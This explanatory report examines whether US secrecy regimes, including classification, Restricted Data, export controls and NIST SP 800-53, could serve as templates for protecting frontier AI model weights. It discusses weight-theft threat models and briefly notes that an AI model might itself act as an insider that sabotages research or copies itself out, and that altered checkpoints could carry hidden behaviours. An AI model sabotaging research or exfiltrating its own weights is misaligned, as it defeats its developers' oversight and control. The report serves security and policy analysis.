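# Classified-information and defense security standards as templates for protecting AI model weights

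## What model weights are and how government protects secrets

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training starts with near-random numbers and adjusts them, over weeks or months and at great cost, until the model does something useful. The weights of the most capable ("frontier") models are among the most valuable files a company can own. The United States has spent about eighty years writing rules for secrets in private hands, including those in weapons plants, aircraft factories and, more recently, cloud data centers. Security researchers now look to those rules as a template for protecting weights. Whether the template fits depends on both engineering and law, and most of the relevant law does not apply to an AI company's own model.

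### The file and its copies

The size of a weight file is simple arithmetic. Take a model with one trillion parameters (another word for the individual weights) and store each in one byte:

1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 1 byte = 1,000,000,000,000 bytes = 1 terabyte

A file of one trillion model weights takes up two terabytes at two bytes per weight, a common precision in training. It takes up one terabyte at one byte per weight and 500 gigabytes at four bits. A drive from an ordinary electronics shop can hold the file at any of these sizes.

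To run a model, a computer turns the user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights layer by layer, and turns the result back into text. It needs the weights, a fairly short program that specifies the order of the operations, and enough accelerators, the specialized chips (such as GPUs) on which models train and run. The computation works the same way for anyone who has the file. A company can encrypt its weights in storage, but the chip has to compute on the unencrypted numbers, and a thief who gets those has the model. The thief also needs hardware, but a serious thief could get it without much difficulty. If each accelerator has 192 gigabytes of memory, six can hold the terabyte of weights. The thief doesn't have to pay for the training run, on which the company spent most of its money for the model.

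Such a theft is also hard to notice, because copying leaves the original in place, and impossible to reverse, because nobody can recall the copy. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, Thiergart (2025) adds that a thief can remove the safety training a developer added before release. She also worries about protecting a lab's research methods, which may amount to a couple of lines of code and are therefore harder to guard than a terabyte of data.

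A model's weights exist in many copies. During training, they are split across the memory of a large cluster of accelerators. The cluster periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and training state, so that a crash does not lose the whole run. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, keeps two extra numbers for every parameter, often at higher precision, so a full checkpoint can be several times the size of the weights alone, and a long run can leave many checkpoints in storage. Once the model is in service, the inference servers (the machines that answer users' requests) also load the weights. One group of accelerators holds one full copy, and a company with millions of users needs many groups, sometimes in data centers that belong to another firm. The research machines on which staff test and modify the model hold more copies. Thiergart said in May 2025 that weights were sometimes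 still on researchers' laptops, though she expected labs to move them back into data centers.

Unlike a document in a safe, a model's weight file is in constant use, and software automatically makes new copies of it.

### Who might steal them

The RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, has mapped 38 ways to attack weights and defined five security levels by the attacker each should stop. The levels start with amateurs and move up through professional criminals looking for easy targets, then crime syndicates and a company's own insiders, to the intelligence services of capable states. *Threat Model*, a part of the draft standard for AI facilities by the SL5 Task Force, describes the worst case as an operation comparable to 1,000 experts, with skills years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Such an attacker can break in over the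 network or in person, tamper with equipment before delivery, read secrets from a chip's electrical side effects, or recruit an employee. An insider can also act without a state's backing. Thiergart cites a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents on chip design. She and the Task Force also count the AI model itself as a possible insider that might sabotage research or copy itself out, although the draft has no measures specific to that threat yet.

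Security Level 5 (SL5) is RAND's term for security that could plausibly thwart top-priority operations by the most capable states. Current best practice at frontier companies falls short of SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts a project to close the gap, acknowledges this on the project's page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

### Three legal families of protected information

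The chip designs in the Google documents were legally the company's trade secrets, and prosecutors charged the engineer with stealing them. Thiergart called the designs "classified", which is reasonable in everyday speech because Google kept them secret, but is legally incorrect. American law has three main categories of information that the government itself protects, and a company's secrets, however valuable, do not automatically belong to any of them.

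The best known is classified information, which a government official has marked Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) defines these levels by the harm a leak could reasonably be expected to cause: damage to the national security, serious damage, or exceptionally grave damage. Only the President, the Vice President, agency heads, other officials the President designates, and government officials with written delegated authority can make the original decision to classify. A contractor who produces something that seems to need classification must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide. The order's sanctions apply to government employees and to the government's contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees. They range from reprimand to loss of access, and separate criminal statutes cover more serious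 leaks.

Restricted Data is nuclear weapons and related information that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes secret. *AI “Born Secret”?*, from Princeton's center for technology policy (CITP), explains that ordinary secrets become classified only when the government acts to classify them, whereas Restricted Data is secret from the moment it is created, even in a private laboratory. The Act can therefore bind people who have never dealt with the government. The Department of Energy administers the category, and the classification order expressly leaves the whole subject to the Act.

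The third family, controlled unclassified information (CUI), is much larger and more routine. It covers unclassified information that law or government policy requires agencies to safeguard, such as export-controlled engineering drawings or personal health records. Agencies designate it using categories based on existing law, regulation or government-wide policy. The rules bind agencies directly and companies mainly through contracts. They apply to information that the government, or someone acting on its behalf, creates or possesses, so a commercial lab's weights fall outside this family too.

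The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), a small body at the National Archives, supervises both the classified and the CUI systems. ISOO's *2019 Report to the President* lists the orders it works under, including Executive Order 13556 on CUI and Executive Order 12829 on classified information in industry. The legal tests for classified information and CUI remain separate, but since 2026 ISOO has issued its guidance on both in a single series of notices because it considers both important to national security.

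### What the classification order does not reach

Executive Order 13526 sets four conditions for classifying anything, and all four must hold. It is worth running a frontier model's weights through them.

An official with classification authority must decide to classify the information, which is easy to arrange. The information must fall into one of eight subject categories, and two seem broad enough to cover model weights: scientific and technological matters relating to the national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems. The official must also find that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage the national security, and must be able to describe the damage. An official could probably describe it quickly for a model that can find and exploit software flaws or speed up weapons research.

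The remaining condition is that the information must be "owned by, produced by or for, or ... under the control of" the US government. A model that a lab trains with its own money, on its own or rented machines, for its own customers, meets none of these descriptions. The limit is deliberate, since the order repeats it in its definition of "information". A lab's own weights are therefore not classifiable by default, however dangerous they may be.

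Some cases are less clear. If a lab builds a version of its model for an intelligence agency under contract, those weights are "produced for" the government, and an official may classify them. What the government learns about a private model is also government information, so an agency could run secret tests on a commercial model and classify the results, while the weights on the company's servers would stay unclassified.

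"Control" is the hardest word, because the order does not define it. The US government recently set up a voluntary scheme under which developers submit new models for government review before release. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), submitted models are to stay in high-security environments for 30 days, with detailed logs of access and limits even on the developer's own employees. A government lawyer could try to argue that this puts a model under government control, but a company that lends something for inspection does not usually give up control of it. Under the order, officials also must not classify information if there is significant doubt about the need to.

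Executive Order 13526 is still in force. In August 2026, the office's director described it as the source of the classification rules when announcing new appeal procedures in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). The implementing regulations in eCFR's *Title 32*, the government's online edition of its rules, were also based on the order that month.

A president could replace the current executive order on classification at any time. Classification rests almost entirely on such orders, with nuclear weapons information as the chief exception. The Knight First Amendment Institute criticizes this dependence in *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*. But a new order could not easily bring private weights into the system, because an executive order is an instruction to the executive branch. A president could delete the ownership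 condition and tell officials to classify a lab's weights as Top Secret, but a company that had signed no contract and held no license could fairly question whether any law required it to comply. Congress passed a statute that settles this question for nuclear weapons information, but it has not passed one for model weights.

### Borrowing the rules and coming under them

Anyone can borrow the content of these regimes, whether or not they are legally bound by it. Most of the standards are public documents, and they consist largely of controls, meaning specified safeguards such as requiring two approvals before an action. A lab can read the standard for a secure room and build one, or forbid any employee to be alone with a server that holds weights. The SL5 Task Force's draft, for example, adapts a federal catalog of controls for voluntary use by labs.

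A lab cannot copy the government's part of the arrangement. It can run background checks, fire employees who break the rules, and sue for stolen trade secrets. But it cannot grant security clearances, search intelligence files for a job applicant's foreign contacts, or make mishandling its files a crime in the way that mishandling classified files is. If management relaxes the rules during a busy quarter, no outside official has the power to object.

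Security standards usually become legally binding through contracts. A company that wants defense business accepts the security clauses that come with it, and may lose the business if it breaks them. Statutes can also make standards binding, as with Restricted Data. The main White House initiatives of June 2026 used neither contracts nor statute to require labs to protect their own weights. Executive Order 14409 created the voluntary review, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as stopping short of licensing. Three days later, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told defense, energy and intelligence officials to help "willing" companies secure their most advanced AI. The help may include personnel vetting, protection for data centers, and the kind of technical support defense contractors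 receive. This is a good offer for labs because it includes some protections no company can reproduce alone, but they are not required to accept it.

On June 12, one week after that memorandum, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, by letter to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by any foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut both models off for every customer to comply, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Lawyers writing in Just Security, an online journal, thought it most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department privately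 inform a company that it needs a license for certain activities.

Export control may let the government bind a private lab over a model it neither owns nor paid for, which the classification order cannot do. That authority is contested. A customer with staff in Canada sued to have the directive struck down, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) warned that treating models themselves as controlled technology could set a precedent well beyond one or two developers. Export control is also a different kind of tool from classification. As Anthropic described it, the directive determined who could use the models but did not prescribe how to guard the weights.

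The table below sets out the regimes that could serve as templates, with export control for comparison. Most regimes in the table apply to a company only once it does business with the government. "National security systems" are the government's own most sensitive computers, used for intelligence, military command and classified work. Edwards (2026), in *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*, reports that a June 2026 policy re-established the committee that sets the rules for these systems and made the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) their national manager.

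| Regime | What it protects | Who runs it | Who must obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified information (Executive Order 13526) | Government information marked Confidential, Secret or Top Secret | Agency officials with classification authority; ISOO oversees | Agencies and their contractors, licensees and grantees |
| Restricted Data (Atomic Energy Act) | Nuclear weapons and related information | Department of Energy | Anyone who holds it, including private parties |
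| CUI (Executive Order 13556) | Unclassified information that law or policy requires agencies to safeguard | Agencies designate; ISOO oversees | Agencies, and companies whose contracts require it |
| Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) | Unclassified defense information on contractors' computers | Defense Department | Defense contractors and subcontractors |
| NIST SP 800-53, a catalog of controls | Federal information systems | National Institute of Standards and Technology writes it; agencies apply it | Federal agencies; others by contract or choice |
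| National security systems policy | Intelligence, military command and classified computer systems | Committee on National Security Systems; NSA director as national manager | Agencies, and firms that run such systems for them |
| FedRAMP cloud authorization | Federal data in commercial clouds | General Services Administration | Cloud companies that sell to agencies |
| Defense impact levels | Defense data in commercial clouds | Defense Information Systems Agency | Cloud companies that sell to the Defense Department |
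| Facility clearances (Executive Order 12829) | Classified information at private companies | Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, for most agencies | Companies that hold a clearance |
| Secure rooms (SCIFs) | The most tightly held intelligence | Director of National Intelligence sets the standard | Agencies and contractors that use such rooms |
| Two-person nuclear custody | Nuclear weapons and critical components | Defense and Energy departments | Military units and contractors with custody |
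| Export controls | Civilian technology with military uses | Commerce Department | Anyone under US jurisdiction |
| SL5 Standard (2026 draft) | Frontier model weights and related research | SL5 Task Force | No one; labs may adopt it |

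## Restricted Data and nuclear weapons design secrecy

Restricted Data is the closest thing American law has to a secrecy rule for knowledge that private people create with their own money. Export controls also apply to private parties, but they mostly restrict what someone sends or shows to foreigners, while the Atomic Energy Act can stop one American from sharing information with another. The Act has been in use for about eighty years, long enough to check how such a rule works in practice.

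### What the Act makes secret

The Manhattan Project, the Army's wartime program to build the atomic bomb, ran under military secrecy. In 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which transferred the work to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, kept the wartime controls on information, and named the protected information Restricted Data. A history of classification on the Federation of American Scientists website describes that law and its 1954 successor as the only US statutes to establish a program for restricting the spread of information. The Department of Energy later inherited the Commission's secrecy powers.

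42 U.S.C. 2014(y) defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data that the government has removed from the category. The definition applies regardless of who owns the data, who paid for it, or whether any official has ever seen it, which is why the data is nicknamed "born secret", a phrase that does not appear in the definition.

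The Department's regulations, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) in the Code of Federal Regulations, are milder than the nickname suggests. New information within the definition is presumed secret only until the Director of the Office of Classification makes a decision. To keep it secret, the Director must find that its release could reasonably be expected to cause "undue risk to the common defense and security". The Director considers whether the information would help another country or a terrorist group obtain a weapon, whether publishing it would benefit public discussion or economic growth, and whether experts already know it so well that classifying it would discredit the system. If there is significant doubt, the Director cannot classify it.

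Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify information that a private party generates without a government contract. They must do so in writing and may not delegate the decision. The Department must then publish a notice, though it can leave out the details. This rule is hard to reconcile with the "born secret" doctrine. If a private inventor's idea becomes Restricted Data only when one of these officials signs, it was not secret from the start, and if it was already secret, the signature seems to add nothing. The regulations lend some support to both readings, since they also apply to anyone who generates information that might qualify as Restricted Data. A cautious inventor would therefore keep the information private until the Department answered.

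### How officials run the system

A trained classifier, who may work for a contractor, makes most decisions by looking up the topic in the Department's classification guides and marking the document to match. The guides list topics in detail and give the classification level for each. If no guide covers the topic, the question goes to the Director, who has 30 days to find existing guidance that applies and 90 days to make a new decision. In the meantime, everyone must protect the document as at least Secret.

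The regulations also presume that some kinds of information are secret and others are open. Detailed designs of nuclear explosives are presumed secret, even for retired weapons. Most information about civilian power reactors is presumed open, but uranium enrichment technology is not. Basic science is also presumed open, and mathematics is the first basic science listed, which complicates writing a similar rule for machine learning.

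The rule on compilation would suit AI better. It allows a large number of unclassified facts to be classified together if their selection, arrangement or completeness adds enough value. A model trained on millions of public documents is arguably such a compilation, at least where it can correctly combine the facts in them.

Restricted Data has the same three levels as ordinary classified information. The Department of Energy issues its own clearances for access to it. A Q clearance covers Restricted Data at every level, while an L clearance covers only Confidential Restricted Data, along with ordinary classified information up to Secret. A clearance makes a person eligible for access, but they must also have a need-to-know, meaning that their work requires the particular information.

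Documents containing Restricted Data stay classified until the Department of Energy decides otherwise, whereas officials who classify under the executive order normally set a date or event after which the secrecy lapses. The Atomic Energy Act requires "continuous review" of what the Department could safely release, and the regulations require a review of each classification guide at least every five years. Members of the public can also propose that the Department declassify something. A leak does not by itself declassify information, and people with access must not confirm or comment on what has leaked.

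Someone who discloses Restricted Data intending to injure the United States can go to prison for life. Someone who only has "reason to believe" that the disclosure will injure the country, or give an advantage to a foreign one, faces up to ten years. The government can also seek a court order to block a disclosure in advance. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of how the government might constrain dangerous AI, reports that prosecutors seldom use the criminal provisions. A trial can expose more secrets, and prosecutors can usually use the Espionage Act instead. In 2008, for example, they charged Ben-Ami Kadish with espionage for giving Israel about 150 documents, some of which contained Restricted Data on nuclear weapons.

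### United States v. Progressive

The best-known test of the Act began when Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a security clearance, used public sources and interviews with scientists and Energy Department employees to work out how a hydrogen bomb operates. He wanted to show that government secrecy gave people a false sense of security. In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, sent his article to the Department and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that a significant portion of the article was Secret Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

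In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the federal district court in Wisconsin had to decide whether to forbid publication of Morland's article. The magazine argued that Morland had only collected what any diligent person could find. The government conceded that some of the material was public, but argued that nobody had put these concepts together before. After reading affidavits from both sides, Warren agreed with the government. He saw ideas in the article that he could not find in the public literature, and he gave weight to the skill Morland had needed to separate relevant facts from irrelevant ones.

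He thought the article might let a medium-sized country avoid some failed approaches and build a hydrogen bomb sooner, though it was not a recipe. Building the bomb takes a large industrial base and many good scientists, and only five countries had managed it in the 26 years or so since the first American test. He decided the case on what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct that error, whereas wrongly allowing it might result in a nuclear war. He offered the parties a panel of mediators, and when that failed he issued the injunction.

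The court order blocking *The Progressive*'s article lasted about six months. The government gave up after other newspapers published the information, and the article appeared in November 1979, according to the entry *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)* in Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia.

Warren's ruling shows that a judge may accept much of what the Act seems to allow. He held that "communicates" includes publishing in a magazine, that the Act was not too vague to enforce, and that it applied to a private writer with no clearance. He also found that the danger would have justified an injunction even without the Act. But no higher court reviewed the case before it became moot, so his ruling binds no other judge, and courts have not settled whether born secrecy is constitutional.

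The judge also quickly found that the magazine had "reason to believe" publication would harm the country. As Princeton CITP points out, he largely inferred this from the danger of the material. Several AI developers have published warnings that their future models could help people build nuclear weapons, so it would be difficult for them to argue in court that they had not considered the possibility.

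### SILEX

SILEX (separation of isotopes by laser excitation) is a uranium enrichment process that Silex Systems, an Australian company, developed privately in the 1990s. An American enrichment company licensed it in 1996, and the American and Australian governments then signed an agreement to cooperate on the technology. In June 2001 the Department of Energy announced in the Federal Register that certain privately generated information about the process was Restricted Data. This is the only publicly known case in which the Department has formally applied this designation to a private technology.

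SILEX is a closer precedent for AI labs than *The Progressive* because the information was valuable commercial property, and its owners wanted to make money from it, not publish it. After the government classified the technology, the owners kept their rights, new American partners invested, and in 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed a commercial plant. So the government can impose secrecy on a private technology without taking it over.

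The case settled very little law, however, because nobody contested it. Silex needed American customers and permits, so it had good reason to cooperate. No court decided whether the government could have classified the process over the company's objection, or whether it would then have owed compensation. The Australian government's agreement also meant that nobody had to decide how far the Act reaches abroad.

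A lab could classify its weights and go on selling access to the model, as Silex's partners planned to sell enriched uranium, but it would also give away more with each sale. Uranium customers learn almost nothing about the laser process that produced it, while model customers get some of the model's abilities with every answer and can use enough answers to train an imitation. An article in Just Security argues that a foreign adversary may not need the weights at all if it can extract controlled technical information through the ordinary web interface.

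### Compartmentation and Klaus Fuchs

Need-to-know was the central security idea of the Manhattan Project. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wrote in his 1962 memoir *Now It Can Be Told* that each person should know what the job required and nothing else. Most of the people at the enrichment plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, watched dials and adjusted knobs without knowing they were working with uranium. Compartmentation (dividing a secret so that few people know much of it) also did more than keep spies out. Alex Wellerstein's history *Restricted Data* (2021) describes how secrecy kept nearly all of Congress from knowing what it was paying for.

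The scientists disliked it, and some of the costs are on record. In his 1975 talk *Los Alamos from Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman described what happened when a colleague visited Oak Ridge. Workers there were storing uranium solutions in ways that risked an accidental chain reaction, because nobody had told them that water makes a smaller quantity dangerous. The Army had to let Feynman explain some of the physics before the plant could be made safe. At Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb, he supervised soldiers who ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers were for. They had solved three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to tell them, they solved nine in three months:

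3 problems ÷ 9 months = 0.33 per month  
9 problems ÷ 3 months = 3 per month

That is nine times as fast. Experience must account for some of the difference, but Feynman said the soldiers began inventing better methods themselves once they understood the purpose.

Los Alamos was already the most open part of the project. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, had insisted on a regular colloquium where the scientific staff could discuss the whole problem. Groves put up with this because he needed the bomb quickly.

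Klaus Fuchs arrived at Los Alamos in August 1944. He was a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain in 1933, and he had been passing secrets to the Soviet Union since 1941. The British had old reports of his politics but cleared him, and Groves accepted their assurance. Fuchs worked on the theory of implosion, the method of setting off the plutonium bomb. In February 1945 he gave an outline of it to Harry Gold, a courier for Soviet intelligence. In June, in Santa Fe, he gave Gold a description and sketch of the bomb, several weeks before its first test. He confessed in January 1950. By then the Soviet Union had tested a close copy of the bomb, and historians often credit espionage with saving it a year or two.

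The Los Alamos colloquium no doubt helped Fuchs, but he had a legitimate need to know the most important things he gave away, because he was calculating them. A second physicist, Theodore Hall, was passing information from the same laboratory without Fuchs's knowledge. Compartmentation limits how much an ordinary employee can betray, but it does much less to limit what people at the center of the work can betray. An AI lab would have the same difficulty with whoever designs its training runs.

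### Comparing weights with weapon designs

A weapon design is an idea, or a collection of ideas. A physicist can carry it out of the building in memory, and cannot hand it back on resigning. Weights are different. Suppose someone could memorize a one-terabyte model and type it out at ten bytes a second, without sleeping:

1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 10 bytes per second = 100,000,000,000 seconds, or about 3,200 years

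A thief has to get model weights out through a machine. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* notes that this is trivial with unrestricted access. But a lab can restrict and measure the data that leaves its systems, which Groves could not do with what Fuchs remembered. In this respect weights are easier to protect than weapon designs, and the most useful safeguards are physical and technical. Their nearest nuclear equivalent is the custody of warheads, which has separate rules.

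Weights are in another respect much harder to protect than bomb designs. A country that knows how a bomb works still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which takes years and large factories to produce. This second barrier has probably done at least as much as secrecy to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. Mark and Scher compare chips to fissile material and algorithms to nuclear science. The comparison works fairly well for training a new model but badly for stolen weights, because running a finished model takes a small fraction of the hardware that trained it.

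Weights also lose their value faster than nuclear weapons designs. On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) reports that even skeptical observers rated it about level with leading public models that were only months old. Moonshot did not need anyone else's secret weights to build it. No one will rediscover a particular set of weights, but other companies can train a model that does the same work.

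Old weights can still do harm. A superseded model is as good at finding software flaws as it was at release, though defenders may have better tools by then. Its owner mainly loses the lead over competitors, and even a lead of a few months may matter. When the magazine argued that other countries would eventually get the hydrogen bomb, Warren replied that timing is sometimes what counts. But a secrecy system with no expiry date and a five-year review cycle would spend much of its effort protecting models that nobody wanted to steal any more.

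Training methods resemble weapon designs much more closely. A person can remember them, since they may amount to a few lines of code, as Thiergart observed, and someone who knows them can reproduce the result with different data and machines. Other researchers can rediscover them, but not necessarily soon. Mark and Scher recount how Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in the United States, agreed in 1940 to withhold a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Withholding the correct result may have delayed them by years.

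Secrecy also hinders people most when it covers the methods they are trying to use, so the lesson of Feynman's calculating soldiers applies far more to methods than to files. Engineers can run an accelerator cluster without their own copy of the weights, but they cannot improve a training method that nobody will explain to them.

### A born-secret law for AI

The existing Act may already cover some models. Princeton CITP's researchers argue that if a model's weights contain nuclear weapons information that the public could retrieve, the weights, or some part of them, might be Restricted Data from the moment of training. They think this is more likely for models with downloadable weights, because users can remove the safeguards. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers and filters the answers, perhaps only the forbidden answers would count as Restricted Data. No court has considered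 any of this. Even if the argument holds, the Act would protect weights only because of their nuclear content, so it would not cover a model that was dangerous because of its hacking ability.

Going further would require a new law from Congress. Mark and Scher describe one that would let certain agencies classify AI research, including private research, though they do not specifically endorse it as a priority. Publishing classified research would carry consequences similar to those for other classified information. They doubt that a president could do this alone. Courts now expect clear permission from Congress before an agency takes on a question of such economic importance, and the Defense Production Act, which an earlier AI order relied on, is meant to secure supplies rather than keep information secret.

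The best argument for such a law is that it would close the gap in the classification order by binding labs that have no government contract and want none. It would also bind their competitors, so no company would lose ground by being careful. Secrecy from creation would prevent a developer from publishing while officials were still deciding whether to object. This matters for weights because nobody can recall them after release.

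The constitutional objection is serious but applies unevenly. A government order that forbids speech in advance is a prior restraint, and courts presume that it violates the First Amendment. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The case's test requires direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation. Warren thought publishing information about the hydrogen bomb met that test. Mark and Scher expect a law restricting AI research to meet it only with hard evidence, and in 2025 they saw no demonstration of AI's destructiveness that a judge could compare with the bomb's.

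A separate dispute is whether weights are speech at all. Mark and Scher think that courts would probably protect training algorithms, which people write, read and discuss, but not weights, which are instructions to a machine. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, makes much the same distinction between weights and source code. But an essay in Lawfare, an online journal on law and national security, argues that language models are themselves "pure speech", so the government would need a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule to restrict them. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, compares a developer's choice of training data and guardrails to an editor's choices, which the Supreme Court protects. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*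 questions whether a model's answers are communication from one human to another, but accepts that some laws about weights could still be unconstitutional.

Rozenshtein's side seems to have the better argument about weights, because people don't read them to find out what the developer thinks. But this is little help to those who want a born-secret law, because the secrets most like weapon designs are the methods, which also have the strongest claim to constitutional protection. A law could restrict weights with less constitutional risk, but the nuclear analogy is weak for weights.

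There is also less need for a secrecy law where a company already wants to keep its weights secret. Requiring such a company to secure its servers does not restrict its speech. The First Amendment problem arises mainly for developers who want to publish their weights and researchers who want to publish their findings. For these groups, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. Under the Supreme Court's existing rules for licenses that affect speech, this would mean clear standards, prompt decisions and review by a judge, and the government would have to justify any refusal. Born secrecy is nearly the opposite, because information stays restricted unless the government acts to release it.

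A law would also need to define the information it restricts, which is much harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. Most physicists can spend a whole career without working on bomb design, but the methods that train a dangerous model also train a translation program. A phrase like "all data concerning" advanced AI would therefore cover much of an industry and several university departments. A narrower definition would have to change as the technology did. Ordinary federal rulemaking can involve two White House reviews of up to 90 days each, with 30 to 60 days of public comment between them. That could take eight months, not counting drafting, and the models in question might be out of date by then. Military and foreign-affairs rules can skip the public comment, and Mark and Scher want Congress to add further exemptions.

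Enforcement would be difficult too. Mark and Scher acknowledge that AI research needs far less specialized material than nuclear weapons do, and that monitoring compliance would be extremely hard. In 1979 the government could not keep one article secret for a year. An American statute would not bind Moonshot. It might well stop American researchers from discussing Moonshot's published methods with each other, just as cleared nuclear scientists must not comment on leaks.

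Congress does not seem close to passing such a law. The nearest bills would give the Energy Department a role in testing models but would not make them secret. A 2025 bill, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and require their developers to hand over weights, code and training data on request. The ATOMIC Act, which the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs announced in July 2026, would have the Department run a seven-year program to evaluate models for nuclear risk. It would apply only to developers that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years. The weights would remain the companies' trade secrets, which the Department would have to protect.

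## The NIST SP 800-53 high baseline and its overlays for AI

If the Energy Department received a lab's weights for testing, federal policy would require it to protect them with controls from NIST SP 800-53, a catalog of safeguards for the government's ordinary computer systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the catalog for free, which makes it the easiest government security standard for a lab to adopt.

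### How an agency uses the catalog

SP 800-53 contains roughly a thousand controls in 20 families. Each control's identifier begins with a two-letter code for its family, so AC-3 is the third control in the access control family. A number in parentheses marks an enhancement, which strengthens the base control. AC-3 requires a system to enforce its access rules, and AC-3(2) also requires two people to approve certain actions.

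Organizations apply only part of the SP 800-53 catalog. A companion volume, NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53B), assigns controls to three baselines, for systems of low, moderate and high impact. Counting enhancements, the low baseline has 149 controls, the moderate 287 and the high 370. These figures are current. NIST added three controls to the catalog in August 2025 as part of an effort to make software updates safer, but its *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* records that it did not change the baselines.

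Agencies use the catalog in a fixed sequence called the Risk Management Framework. Suppose a lab did the same for its checkpoint store, the storage system that holds saved copies of a model in training. After some preparation, such as deciding which machines count as part of the system, it would go through these steps:

1. Categorize the store by how much harm a security failure could cause.
2. Select the matching baseline and tailor it, adding, removing and adjusting controls.
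3. Implement the controls and describe them in a security plan.
4. Assess whether each control works. At the moderate and high levels, the assessors must be independent.
5. Authorize the system. A senior official decides whether to accept the risk that remains.
6. Monitor the system and its controls for as long as it runs.

In a federal agency, a government executive accepts the risk, but in a lab one of the company's own executives would accept it, although much of the damage from a theft might fall on people outside the company.

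Tailoring lets an organization substitute for a control that is impractical, inherit controls from someone else, and fill in the blanks that many controls contain, such as how often to run a test. A lab that rents space in another firm's data center would inherit most of its locks, guards and fire protection from that firm, but it would have to judge whether they were good enough for weights. NIST still requires the organization to account for every control in the baseline, and responsible officials must approve its reasons for leaving any out.

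### Categorizing a weight store

The federal standard FIPS 199 grades a system on confidentiality (keeping information secret), integrity (preventing unauthorized changes) and availability (keeping the system working). The grade is low if a failure would have a limited adverse effect, moderate if the effect would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic. Harm to other organizations and to the nation counts, so a lab could not base the grade only on its own commercial losses.

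For a frontier model's checkpoint store, the confidentiality impact is high because a theft could do severe harm and could not be undone. The integrity impact is also high because someone who can alter a checkpoint could plant a hidden behavior in every later version of the model. The availability impact is arguably moderate. If the store failed for two days, training would stall and many expensive accelerators would sit idle, but the lab could then resume from the last checkpoint.

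Confidentiality: high  
Integrity: high  
Availability: moderate  
Highest value: high, so the high baseline applies (370 controls)

A second standard, FIPS 200, assigns the whole system the highest of its three grades. NIST calls this the high water mark and justifies it on the grounds that the three objectives depend on one another. For example, an intruder who can change the software on an inference server has broken its integrity, and can then use the altered software to copy out the weights.

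The rule also brings in controls that the store may not need. Fifteen controls in the high baseline support only availability and do not appear in the moderate baseline. One of them, CP-9(5), requires the organization to send backups to an alternate site on a set schedule. That is sensible for tax records, but every backup of a checkpoint is another copy to steal. NIST lets an organization drop these controls if a risk assessment supports the decision and the information remains as well protected as before. If the lab dropped all of them, it would have:

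370 − 15 = 355 controls

The moderate baseline still requires an alternate storage site, so the lab would have to secure a second location or justify doing without one.

The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) uses the same catalog for the government's most sensitive computers but selects controls differently, as set out in its Instruction 1253 (CNSS, 2022). The instruction keeps the grades for confidentiality, integrity and availability separate and links each control to the objectives it supports. The checkpoint store would get the controls for high confidentiality, high integrity and moderate availability, without the extra controls for high availability. This allows 27 combinations of grades (3 × 3 × 3), where NIST has three baselines. This method takes more work, but it suits weights better because their secrecy matters much more than uninterrupted service.

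### What the controls would mean for weights

The table shows how some of the catalog's controls apply to a checkpoint store or an inference server. "No" in the last column means an organization could leave out the control and still meet the high baseline.

| Family | Control | What it would mean for weights | In the high baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | AC-6(3), network access to privileged commands | Administrators could run powerful commands on the checkpoint store over the network only for a compelling, documented reason | Yes |
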